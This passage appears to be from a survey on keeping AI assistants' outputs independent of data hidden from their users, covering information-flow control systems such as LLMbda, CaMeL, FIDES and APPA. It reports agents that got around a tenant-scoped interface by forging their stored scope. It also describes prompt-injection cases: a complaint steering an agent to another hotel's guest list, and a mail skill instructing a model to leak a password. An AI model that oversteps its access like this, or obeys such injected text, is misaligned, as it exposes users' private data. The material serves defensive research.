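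The length of the result list can reveal hidden files. Suppose the search engine selects the ten best matches and then removes the files that Ben may not open. Ben has written 20 notes that mention a company called Halvorsen, so a search for the name should give him ten results. If he gets seven, he knows that three of the ten best matches are files he can't open. An assistant that searches for him also receives seven documents instead of ten, so its context depends on the hidden files too.

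The other is the word statistics behind the ranking, which Büttcher and Clarke analyze. Many engines give more weight to rare words. A common formula for the weight of a word is

log(N / n),

where N is the number of files in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If n counts hidden files, the weight depends on them, and so does the order of the results. Büttcher and Clarke show that a user can find out how many files on the whole system contain a word by creating and deleting files of his own and watching how they score or rank.

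A made-up example shows how this can work with ranks alone. Suppose no file that Ben can read mentions Halvorsen. He creates two files of equal length, one containing "Halvorsen" once and the other containing an invented word once. He also puts the invented word in a third file, and then searches for both words together. If no hidden file mentions Halvorsen, the name appears in one file and the invented word in two, so the file with the rarer word, "Halvorsen", comes first. If two or more hidden files mention Halvorsen, the name is the more common word, and the same file comes last. Ben can then add the invented word to more files until the order changes, and so estimate how many hidden files contain the name, even though the engine never shows him any of them.

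Büttcher and Clarke report that removing forbidden files at the end works well for searches that only list the files containing certain words. For ranked searches, they built a second version that applies the permissions while it processes the query, so all the counts come from files the user may search. This version resists the attacks on the first one. *Multi-User File System Search* (Buettcher, 2007) develops the same approach further. A mediator for an assistant should likewise apply Ben's permissions before the engine ranks anything. This closes the leak only for a view that leaves out timing, because search times may still depend on hidden files if the engine has to read a shared list of every place a word occurs.

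### Taking permissions from the session

To apply Ben's permissions, the mediator has to identify him as the user it is working for. Many services let the caller specify a customer, then check that the caller has access to that customer's data. Baig and colleagues explain that this is risky with an agent because a model generates the tool arguments, and anyone who can place text in its context can influence them, whereas an ordinary program's code determines which customer it specifies.

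Suppose a manager runs several hotels, each a separate tenant, and asks an agent to summarize a complaint at one of them. The complaint contains injected instructions to look up guests at another hotel, and the agent sends a request naming that hotel. The service checks the manager's permissions, finds that she has access to both hotels, and returns the guest list. The permission check worked correctly, but whoever wrote the complaint chose which hotel the agent queried.

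Baig and colleagues removed the tenant from the tools' arguments. The server instead reads the tenant from a signed login token and adds the restriction to each database query, below the level of the tools. The model can ask for reservations between two dates, but not for another tenant's reservations. They compared the designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In the 41 trials that gave the agent a plausible reason to read outside its scope, it tried 26 times, and the version with a correctly checked tenant argument served all 26 requests. Without the argument, the agent couldn't make such a request through any tool call. However, in 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the interface by forging the stored scope, which they could write to, so the scope has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

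The rest of the system can undo this protection. In the database that Baig and colleagues studied, a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a customer record that another hotel had created. A query that restricted the bookings but not the customer records would reveal that guest's details to the wrong hotel. In one such relationship, 15.72% of the rows linked records belonging to different tenants. Programs also often reuse database connections to save time. If a connection still carries Ana's permissions when it is reused for Ben's run, a correctly written query will give him her data. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request. Opening each one took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although they measured this over a private network that made connections slower than usual.

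Their security goal is that every row returned belongs to a tenant the user may access. They argue from stated assumptions that the system meets this goal, but don't offer a machine-checked proof. Even if the system does meet it, it can lack noninterference. Suppose all the hotels share one counter for booking numbers. One hotel takes booking 48,210 on Monday, and its next booking, on Tuesday, is 48,950. Its manager can work out that the other hotels took 739 bookings in between, although she has seen only her own hotel's rows.

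### Replies that several people read

When an assistant posts in a group channel, its reply becomes part of every member's view. If Ben and Carl are both in the channel, the reply has to be independent of everything hidden from either of them. The assistant's context may therefore contain only data that every member may see, along with the messages in the channel. If only Ben may see his department's budget and only Carl may see the server logs, the assistant can't use either when it writes to both of them.

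The earlier test for users who compare notes pooled everything that at least one member of a group may see, to determine what the group can find out. It assumes that Ben may tell Carl about the budget, but that doesn't permit the assistant to tell Carl first.

OpenAI applied a version of the all-readers rule when it let several people share a conversation with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT doesn't use its personal memory, which stores what it has learned about one user, in group chats, and it doesn't create new memories from those chats. So information can't pass through memory between Ana's private chats and the group chat in either direction.

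Other features of the product could still make replies depend on something a member doesn't know. When somebody adds people to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copies it into the new group chat, so the new members can read any earlier replies that drew on personal memory. ChatGPT also chooses between models partly by the subscription plan of the person it is answering, so the quality of a reply could hint at that person's plan. And if any member is under 18, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everyone. This is a sensible protection, but if the answers become noticeably more cautious when somebody joins, the others may guess that the new member is a minor. A company that wants such dependence should treat it as a deliberate release of information.

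OpenAI has since begun to withdraw the feature. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. Existing chats remain available, but are read-only in the UK.

Channels also gain members. If Dana joins next week and can scroll back, she can read replies that the assistant wrote for a different set of people. The company can hide the earlier messages from her, or it can ask whoever adds her to approve sharing them.

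### A guarantee for every possible model

A particular assistant may not need all six conditions. The masked assistant, with its secret coin toss, receives the folder but reveals nothing about it to Ben. We know this only because we know exactly what the assistant does with the folder. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible model, the context's distribution must be independent of the hidden data.

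This is also an original derivation. The simplest argument is that a model could copy its context into its reply. If the context has a different distribution under h than under h′, so does the reply Ben receives.

A mediator might block such a reply, but that isn't enough to restore the guarantee. Suppose only that it delivers the replies "yes" and "no" unchanged. Let C be the context, and let ε be the total variation distance between its distributions under h and h′. If ε is greater than 0, there is a set E of contexts with

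P(C ∈ E | h) − P(C ∈ E | h′) = ε.

For example, E could be the set of contexts that contain the pessimistic forecast. A model could answer "yes" if the context is in E and "no" otherwise. The probability that Ben sees "yes" then differs by ε between h and h′, so his view depends on the hidden data. The same argument applies to conversations if the mediator delivers replies unchanged, because a model that copies every context into its replies would show Ben the whole sequence of contexts.

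Protecting against every possible model is reasonable even though the company uses only one, and that one probably doesn't sort its contexts in this way, because language models follow instructions. A document in the context could contain an instruction to begin the reply with "yes" if the forecast is pessimistic, and an ordinary model might follow it. Baig and colleagues similarly assume that an attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour and require their protection to hold anyway, because successful tests can only put a likely upper limit on how often an agent fails, and can't show that it never will. This protection also prevents the assistant from using the hidden data when a well-behaved model would have used it harmlessly.

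### When the contexts are almost the same

Sometimes a mediator can't make the contexts exactly independent of the hidden data but can keep the difference small. A shared search index might change the results of one query in a hundred, for example. As noted earlier, processing never increases the total variation distance, so the model can't make such a difference larger. To see why, let K(A | c) be the probability that a model with context c gives a reply in some set A. Then

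P(Y ∈ A | h) − P(Y ∈ A | h′) = Σ [P(C = c | h) − P(C = c | h′)] · K(A | c),

where the sum runs over all contexts c. Since K is always between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if K is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of the context. So if that distance is ε, the distance between the distributions of Ben's reply is at most ε for any model. The model that answers "yes" or "no" reaches this limit, so no better bound holds for all models. The calculation assumes that the mediator treats the reply in the same way whatever the hidden data is.

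Over a conversation the differences can add up. Suppose that after any history Ben could have seen, the distance between the possible next contexts is at most ε. We can then match up runs under h and h′ so that they stay identical through each turn with probability at least 1 − ε. After n turns they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the distance for the whole conversation is at most

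1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 for one turn and about 0.39 for 50 turns. The distance has to stay small after every possible history, including the one in the earlier example where Ben copies the reference number.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a closely related result about agents that act too soon. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the records contain one matching reservation in one possible world and two in another. They call two such worlds *observationally equivalent* if, after any history, every lookup the agent may make returns results with the same distribution in both. Any agent is then equally likely in both worlds to act before asking its first question. The proof is also by induction. If the histories have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the agent's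 next moves and the results of its next lookups. When the worlds only look similar, the probabilities of acting before asking differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of the transcript up to the agent's first question or action.

This is a problem for Zhao and colleagues, who want the agent to be more careful when there are two reservations. No agent can be if its lookups don't show the difference. Adding a warning to the prompt or a check before each action doesn't help, because it reduces the probability of acting by the same amount in equivalent worlds. The same fact is a protection in the case of Ben's assistant, which can't react to a folder that doesn't affect anything it reads.

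Experiments with 36 agents fit the theory. With a search tool that returned only the first match, the agents acted in 80% of runs when there was one reservation and in 79% when there were two. When the tool listed both reservations, they acted in only 20%. Telling the agents to act only within what the user had authorized made most of them much more cautious. Even then, with the first-match tool, each agent's rate of acting differed by no more than 9 percentage points between one record and two. The worlds weren't perfectly equivalent, because the records had different numbers and details.

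Zhao and colleagues' result stops at the agent's first question because the user's answer might differ between the worlds. For example, a traveller knows how many flights she has booked, and that number might differ. The proof for Ben can continue through the whole conversation because anything he knows and is allowed to know about the company counts as visible data, which is the same in both cases.

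### Can a review before deployment replace the mediator?

Companies add abilities to agents by installing *skills*, packages of instructions and code that other people may have written. It would be convenient to review a skill once and then let it run without further checks. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls just before they run, and examines when a review can justify skipping further checks.

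Their formal criterion is an approximate version of probabilistic noninterference. Let c be everything in the context except a secret s, and let Out(c, s) be the distribution of everything the agent sends out, including its tool calls and final answer, when it runs behind a given mediator. The criterion requires

TV(Out(c, s₀), Out(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

for every c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁. Since the comparison covers the exact output, it includes secrets that the agent encodes, paraphrases or splits into pieces.

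Li and colleagues use a mail skill to show the limits of review. Its code only sends an email with whatever text the model supplies, and the skill includes written instructions for composing that text. In a safe version, the instructions contain a fixed template, while in a malicious version they direct the model to copy a password from its context. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who looks only at the code cannot tell them apart.

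Their theorem generalizes the example. Suppose a review gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking version, and an attacker can produce a context in which the leaking version violates the limit δ. Then a sound review process can't exempt either version from runtime checks on those emails, because equal verdicts lead to equal decisions. Exempting the safe version would also exempt the leaking one, and its emails would then violate the limit.

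The theorem doesn't rule out reviews that can tell the two versions apart. Reading the instructions as well as the code would expose the malicious mail skill. But a reviewer who uses software to extract what the instructions do may have the same problem if an attacker can change the instructions' meaning without changing what the software extracts.

There is also a positive result, for cases where analysis of the code is enough. Let z be the inputs that the model supplies to a piece of code, and let F(z, s) be what the code sends out. Suppose a verifier proves that

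F(z, s₀) = F(z, s₁) for all z, s₀ and s₁,

and that this covers whether the code sends anything at all and any details visible from outside. Suppose also that the mediator's treatment of each call depends only on that call, and that z has the same distribution for every secret. Then the output at that point has the same distribution for every secret too, and the company can remove the check there.

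Almost all the difficulty is in the last assumption, that the model's choice of inputs is independent of the secret. Li and colleagues point out that this is noninterference of the model itself. A proof about the code doesn't establish it. The assumption holds for a call whose inputs are fixed in the code, but it fails for the mail skill, where the model writes the email from a context that may contain the password. The six conditions above would satisfy the assumption, but only by keeping the password out of everything that influences the model's choices.

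PACE is designed for agents that have secrets in their contexts, but Li and colleagues don't claim it provides noninterference. It tracks declared routes from protected data to outside effects and checks whether the user's request authorizes each effect. In tests on eight benchmarks, it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. These tests measure how often attacks achieve their goal, so they don't estimate δ. Li and colleagues also note that an observer can learn from PACE's refusals, but they don't prove a limit on how much.

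## What can label tracking guarantee when the agent must read hidden data?

Keeping the acquisition folder out of the model's context protects the folder from Ben, but some jobs require the model to read it. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarize the folder for her and then send Ben the room number for Thursday's budget meeting. Ben's message shouldn't depend on the folder, even though the assistant has to read the folder to write Ana's summary. *Information-flow control* is a way to enforce this. The system labels each piece of data, passes the label on to whatever it computes from that data, and blocks any message whose label doesn't allow the recipient to read it.

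A label can list the people who may read something, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If Ana and the finance director may read the folder, and Ana, Ben and Carl may read the calendar, then only Ana may read a text that draws on both. The system keeps only the people on both lists, so the list can shrink but never grow as the system combines more data.

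In ordinary code, the system can track each value separately. A language model computes every token of its reply from the whole context, so any word in the folder may influence any word in the reply. If the folder is in the context when the model writes "Room 4.12", the message has to carry the folder's label, even if the model copied the number from the calendar. The system then blocks the message although it reveals nothing about the folder. This problem, called *over-labelling*, affects everything the assistant tries to send Ben for the rest of that conversation.

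### Reading in a separate conversation

One remedy is to read the folder in one conversation and write to Ben in another. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison described such a design, the *dual-LLM pattern*, to protect agents from injected instructions. A planning model decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data, but it has no tools and can only return values. The planner passes these values on by name without seeing their contents.

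The same arrangement works for hidden data. The planner has the second model summarize the folder, and the system stores the result as "summary 1". The planner sends summary 1 to Ana, then looks up the room number and sends it to Ben. Since the folder's text never enters the planner's context, the message to Ben needs only the calendar's label.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) turns this idea into a system with a formal model. An isolated planner writes a structured plan from trusted data, and other components carry it out and refine it. Garby and colleagues credit the paper with proving a form of noninterference for this fixed design. But according to Costa and colleagues, the working version still lets untrusted data affect the plan indirectly, so the proof doesn't fully apply to the program people would run.

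Garby and colleagues' language, *LLMbda*, lets a programmer express this separation in code. It treats a conversation with a model as part of a program's state. A program can send a prompt and sample a reply, *clear* the conversation, or *fork* it, which runs some steps on a temporary copy and then restores the original. Ana's assistant can fork the conversation, read the folder in the copy, keep the summary as a labelled value, and continue in the original conversation, which never contained the folder.

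Separate conversations don't help if what Ben receives has to depend on the hidden data. If Ana says, "Invite Ben only if the folder mentions Halvorsen," she is asking for declassification, and somebody has to approve it as such.

### How LLMbda tracks labels

In the simplest version of LLMbda, a value can be labeled secret, untrusted, both or neither. A value computed from several others gets all their labels. Only the "secret" label matters in Ben's case.

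A conversation has a label too. When the program adds a secret message, the whole conversation becomes secret, and so does every later reply in it. If one of those replies contains code to run, the interpreter runs it under the conversation's label, so whatever the code computes is also secret.

The interpreter also labels the current *control flow*, the decisions that led to the step it is running. If a branch depends on a secret, the interpreter treats everything computed inside that branch as secret too. This covers leaks like the earlier one, in which a public variable showed whether a secret number was odd.

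This still leaves the case where the branch doesn't run. Garby and colleagues give a program that first tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program adds the message "Set x=true". Either way, it then asks the model for x. The interpreter could label the conversation secret when the program adds the extra message, but if the secret is false, the program never adds it and the conversation stays public. The label would then depend on the secret, and other parts of the program could use the difference.

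LLMbda instead stops the run as soon as a secret-dependent branch tries to add to a public conversation. Austin and Flanagan introduced this *no-high-upgrade* rule for ordinary programs. A program can still add secrets to a conversation outside such a branch, and the label then rises at the same point in every run, whatever the folder contains.

### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL, the defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter checks where its data may go, shows what can happen without this rule. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter raises a variable's label only in the branch that actually runs. A version of their example for Ben's case has two variables, a and b, which both start as true and public:

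1. If the company plans an acquisition, set a to false.
2. If a is true, set b to false.
3. If b is true, send Ben an email.

| | Acquisition planned | No acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| a after step 1 | false, secret | true, public |
| b after step 2 | true, public | false, public |
| Step 3 | Ben gets an email | no email |

If an acquisition is planned, the interpreter skips the assignment in step 2, so it never marks b as secret. If not, it skips the assignment in step 1, so a is still public when the program uses it. In both cases b ends up labeled public but equal to the secret, and the email passes the check. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

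The no-high-upgrade rule would stop the run at step 1 if the company plans an acquisition, because a branch that depends on a secret would change a public variable. Ben would then get no email whether or not an acquisition is planned. He could learn something only by noticing that the run had stopped, a leak that termination-insensitive noninterference allows.

The other gap is the retry loop outside CaMeL's interpreter, described earlier. Keeping the loop inside LLMbda closes this gap, but an error message from a failed attempt then carries the labels of the data involved. Any plan the model writes after reading the message would carry those labels too, and the agent could do very little with the plan.

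Their agent therefore has the model write a plan and first try it on made-up data, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. If the plan fails, the model can read the error and try again, because the error doesn't depend on any real file. The model then writes a final version, which the agent runs on the real data. However, the model can't fix problems that appear only in that final run.

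### Replacing hidden steps with a dummy

To prove that every LLMbda program has termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, Garby and colleagues need a distribution like ω in the earlier definition, which gives every visible result at least as much probability as each of the two real distributions does. They get it by imagining an interpreter that, whenever a label becomes one that Ben may not see, skips that step and uses an empty dummy value instead.

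The imaginary interpreter gives the same distribution for every state of the folder, because it skips everything that depends on the folder. It also gives each visible result at least as much probability as the real interpreter does. A hidden step can't change anything visible, so it can only affect Ben's results by stopping the run, and skipping the step removes that possibility. This part of the proof needs the no-high-upgrade rule, because without it a hidden step could add to a public conversation and change the visible results. The imaginary interpreter's probabilities add up to at most 1, as the definition requires.

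An original example shows how the three distributions relate. The assistant first summarizes the folder for Ana in a fork. It then drafts Ben's plan in a conversation that doesn't include the folder, and recommends a freeze with probability 0.3. If the company plans an acquisition, the folder is longer, and summarizing it crashes the whole run 10% of the time.

| | Freeze | No freeze | No result |
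|---|---|---|---|
| Real, acquisition planned | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Real, no acquisition | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Dummy summary | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

The dummy summary can't crash, so the last row is at least as large as both real rows for every result. If we count only the results, the distance between the real rows is ½(0.03 + 0.07) = 0.05, the most the guarantee permits at these failure rates. If Ben can also see crashes, the distance is 0.10. All of the leak comes from the crashes rather than the wording of the draft.

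Smith and Alpízar used a similar proof for simpler programs, deleting the hidden parts of each program's text before running it. This is impossible for an agent whose model writes some of the code during the run, so Garby and colleagues remove the hidden steps as they occur. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also wrote the interpreter that calls the model in Lean. Their theorem about random tables of replies, mentioned earlier, connects this interpreter to the noninterference proof. This closes the kind of gap between proof and program that Costa and colleagues found in the 2024 system.

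### What the proof assumes about the model

The main assumption is that the distribution of a reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. After the assistant returns from the fork in which it read the folder, the model must retain nothing about the folder outside that conversation. The theorem would no longer apply if the service behind the model stored information from one call and used it in the next. The result about the interpreter also requires each reply to be sampled independently.

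The proof doesn't assume that the model follows instructions, recognizes attacks or writes sensible code. It also doesn't restrict how the software turns a reply into code. Even if a hostile model could write any program, the interpreter would track labels through it.

The guarantee still depends on the people who build the tools to label data correctly and place a check before every action that could reveal it. If someone mistakenly labels the folder as public, the system will treat it as public. LLMbda models all data sources as part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation because real databases and websites also change independently of the program.

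LLMbda's *endorse* operation marks untrusted data as trusted. An agent may need it to pay a bill from an uploaded file, for example. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. They note that swapping the two kinds of label gives a matching result for declassification, which means releasing a secret. Declassifying can't weaken the protection against untrusted data, but this version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that secrets stay hidden.

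### What FIDES lets through

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft chose a weaker guarantee for their system, FIDES. Its planner stores a tool's result in a variable if reading the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or read its contents and accept the stricter label. The system checks the labels before each tool call.

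For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*. To define it, take one run and write down the steps the agent took. These steps amount to a function g, which turns the stored data at the start into the stored data at the end. If d₁ and d₂ are two states of the data, and =_L means "agree on everything Ben may see", explicit secrecy requires

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

So if the agent took the same steps with a different folder, Ben would see the same thing. But the condition doesn't establish whether the agent would have taken the same steps.

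An original example, based on the published rules, shows the difference. The assistant finds two planning templates on the web, one for a cautious year and one for expansion. FIDES labels both as readable by anyone and stores them in variables because web pages are untrusted. Ana then has the assistant open the folder and send Ben the cautious template if the company plans an acquisition, or the expansion template if it doesn't. FIDES checks whether Ben may read the chosen template, and the check passes because the template keeps its own label even though the planner chose it after reading the folder.

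This run satisfies explicit secrecy because, if we fix the steps, Ben gets the cautious template whatever the folder contains. But Ben can tell from the template whether there is an acquisition, so the total variation distance is 1. FIDES would have blocked the message if the model had written the text itself after opening the folder, because that text would have carried the folder's label.

FIDES is stricter about untrusted data. For actions with serious consequences, its policy checks the tool's arguments and also requires the decision to call the tool to come from a trusted context. The company could add a similar check for secrets and block the template because the planner chose it in a secret context. But Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, since in practice it would forbid any action visible to others after the agent has read anything secret.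 They note that other systems, such as TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, use explicit secrecy for the same reason.

Garby and colleagues object that this guarantee is weakest for programs in which data can easily become control flow, such as agents that write their own code. They credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but only for one agent loop with a fixed structure. Explicit secrecy, as Costa and colleagues state it, also assumes that the model is deterministic.

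Explicit secrecy is useful against an attacker who tries to have a document copied to an outside address, because copying is a direct flow of data. It isn't enough for the bank in the earlier example, whose traders must get the same advice whether or not there is a deal. An assistant could satisfy explicit secrecy and still use the deal to choose between two public research notes, in which case the bank would have traded on what it knew.

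### Attempts to avoid over-labelling

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to label each reply more precisely in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for the messages that influenced the reply, generates the reply again from those messages alone, and uses only their labels. If the folder didn't matter for the room number, the second reply can go to Ben.

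The second reply can't depend on the text of a message that the system left out, but the system's choice of which messages to include can depend on that text. The earlier problem with the two budget forecasts can then return. Suppose the analysis selects the pessimistic forecast only when the company plans an acquisition. The system drops the folder whether or not an acquisition is planned, and it labels the draft as safe for Ben even though the draft still depends on the folder.

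The noninterference theorem therefore doesn't hold in general. It would hold if the system chose the messages without using hidden data, or if the reply also carried the labels of everything used to choose them. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues, can also produce wrong labels, because it estimates which inputs mattered and the estimate can miss an influence. The estimate comes from a judging model or from the model's attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens.

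Costa and colleagues propose limiting the size of an answer instead. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and the label records what kind of answer it is. A policy may then allow a yes or no where it would block free text. This makes sense as a defense against injected instructions, because an attacker can't fit a new command into the word "yes". It is riskier for secrets, because a one-word answer to "Is the company planning an acquisition?" can reveal one. This approach replaces the theorem with a limit on the amount of information released, and that limit grows with each question.

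### Recovering from a blocked action

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict labels and addresses what an agent should do after a check blocks it. It proves that reading more data can never unblock a message that the recipient isn't allowed to receive, because reading can only make the label stricter. The system then searches for a way to proceed that the company has approved in advance.

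An *authority*, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, can approve the call. The approval covers only that exact call and changes no labels, so the agent can't reuse it for a different message. Alternatively, an approved program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also read the data in a temporary branch that returns only an answer of a fixed form, so the main conversation keeps its label.

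Kravchenko and colleagues state that this is "not general noninterference". Their theorems show that every release outside the normal rules has an approval, and that an attacker who controls all the text the model reads can't obtain an approval beyond the authority's mandate. But an approval may depend on the folder, in which case what Ben receives depends on it too. Information from the folder may also reach Ben through the branches, because they share a log of completed actions that later checks use. A branch could apparently read the folder and complete some harmless action only if there is an acquisition. The log entry for that action could then determine whether a later call passes.

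APPA fixes a weakness in simpler monitors. Suppose a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A monitor that checks only the agent's current label allows the call, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. Before deciding whether to allow the call, APPA adds the label of the data the tool is expected to read. It then checks the actual result before the model receives it.

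A company might also let a model decide which secrets to release. APPA permits this, since its authority can be a language model. To see why the theorem wouldn't survive, suppose the assistant writes Ben's draft without the folder and recommends a freeze with probability 0.3. A judging model with access to the folder then worries that a freeze might hint at the acquisition. If there is one, it blocks half of the drafts that recommend a freeze:

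| | Freeze | No freeze | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition planned | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| No acquisition | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

The distance is 0.15, and if the judge blocks a draft, Ben knows for certain that there is an acquisition. The drafts were independent of the folder until the judge screened them. The company could count the judge's decisions as an approved release, but the policy would then permit whatever the judge lets through.

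Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, left declassification out of their agent, PRUDENTIA. They argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask a person about each tool call. PRUDENTIA can, however, ask its user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks that each require approval, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

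### What enforcement costs

The published tests of these systems measure resistance to injected instructions, not independence between users. An attacker plants text in a file or message, and the test measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. Costa and colleagues' tests used only trust labels, not confidentiality labels, to decide what FIDES should hide from the planner. The results also show how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete when strict checks are on.

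Garby and colleagues tested their agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work. It has 16 tasks, which they ran three times each, for a total of 48 runs per model. They also ran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
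| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The LLMbda agent did about as well as CaMeL without checks, and with GPT-5.2 it completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the two systems track labels, because the LLMbda agent's tools had looser rules and its plans could endorse untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the agent's score fell from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5 and from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus. The scores are also uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the 95% interval for the score of 36 (75%) extends about 19 percentage points in each direction.

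The security test combined each task with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with three models. Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan endorsed the file, so the labels couldn't stop the payment. Without the ability to endorse files, the agent would not have made this payment, but it also couldn't have paid a genuine bill from a file.

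Most of the 1,296 runs were weak tests of the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The model writes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so these attacks generally fail even without label checks. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including the two in which the attack succeeded.

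Some of the failures under these policies come from the tasks themselves. A system by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, which uses a programming language's type checker to enforce similar policies, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Garby and colleagues report that Zhou and coauthors concluded that many of the tasks require flows no secure policy would allow.

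Costa and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must see some data before it can decide what to do next. It must do so in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the chat tasks, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the general office tasks. With GPT-4o, an agent that kept everything in one conversation completed 98.8% of banking tasks without checks and 37.5% with them. FIDES, which hides data in variables, completed 65% without checks and 52.5% with them. Hiding data therefore reduced the number of tasks lost to the checks, although without checks FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the simple agent. Costa and colleagues attribute part of this gap to GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and a stronger model, o1, did better.

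An agent can still complete a task after an action is blocked if a person can approve that action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES, but gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid reading untrusted data too early. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. On the WASP benchmark, it needed none. The count involved no real people and assumes that the user would approve every blocked action in a task that succeeds.

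Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents with APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. They judged each run by the final state of the simulated system rather than by asking another model. This is good evidence that the checks stopped the attacks they tried under the policies they wrote, but their tests would not have counted a recommendation that changes with a secret as an attack.

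## Which shared components can carry one user's data into another user's output?

The proofs for label tracking assume that a reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. On a real service, a reply also depends on the model's training documents, the agent's memory, and sometimes the other requests the server is processing at that moment. Each of these can make Ben's replies depend on Ana's data even if every label check works correctly.

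### Weights

Suppose the company tunes the assistant's model on all its internal documents so that the assistant can answer questions about the products and write in the house style. *Tuning* continues a model's training on new text, and each document changes the weights a little. If the documents include the acquisition folder, every reply Ben gets comes from weights that depend on it. Checking his permissions when he sends a request can't prevent this, because the weights have already changed.

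*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) defines noninterference for models trained on data that some users may not access. It divides the training data into *security domains*, such as the files of one project, and each user may access some of the domains. If two training sets contain the same data in every domain Ben may access, the models trained on them must give him the same distribution of outputs for every request. Documents hidden from him must not affect when a reply ends either.

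To meet this definition, they train a separate module, called an *expert*, on each domain. When Ben sends a request, a gating step picks the most relevant experts from those he may use, and another step combines their outputs or their weights. Both steps must work without information from the domains he may not use, so the company can't train the gating step on all its data, even though designers of modular models often do. If somebody changes the acquisition folder, only the expert for its domain changes, and Ben's requests never use that expert.

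This protects whole domains, not single documents. If the folder is in a finance domain and Ben may access the rest of that domain, the finance expert can carry the folder's contents into his drafts. To prevent this, the company would have to put the folder in its own domain before training.

Tuning a separate model for each combination of permissions instead could require up to 2ᵐ models for m domains, so ten domains could need 1,024 models rather than ten experts. Tiwari and colleagues tested their design on the language models GPT-2 and OPT, using Reddit communities and code repositories as domains. Compared with training only on public data, their design improved perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by 38% for ordinary text and by 44% to 62% for code. Replies took at most 1.9% longer when the experts ran in parallel. Both models are small by current standards,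 and a current model may gain less because it already handles many office tasks without tuning.

A company could also train one model on everything, tell it each user's permissions, and train it to withhold what that user may not see. This may reduce how often the model discloses restricted documents, but it doesn't provide noninterference, because the weights that produce Ben's reply still depend on the folder. As with an instruction in the context, testers can only measure how well the training worked.

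The company can avoid the problem by leaving restricted documents out of training and letting the assistant look them up under each user's permissions. Permission changes then take effect immediately, whereas removing a document from an expert would require retraining the expert. Tiwari and colleagues expect companies to want both methods, because tuning is better for learning a writing style or a large amount of material.

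### Memory

Many agents store notes from earlier conversations and search them when a new request arrives. If one store holds everybody's notes, a search for Ben can return Ana's. MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), traced leaks between users to this cause. In its tests with synthetic users, dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership after the search could block the leak. Checking after the search may still fall short of noninterference because, as with the shared search index, Ana's entries can take up places in the results that would otherwise go to Ben's.

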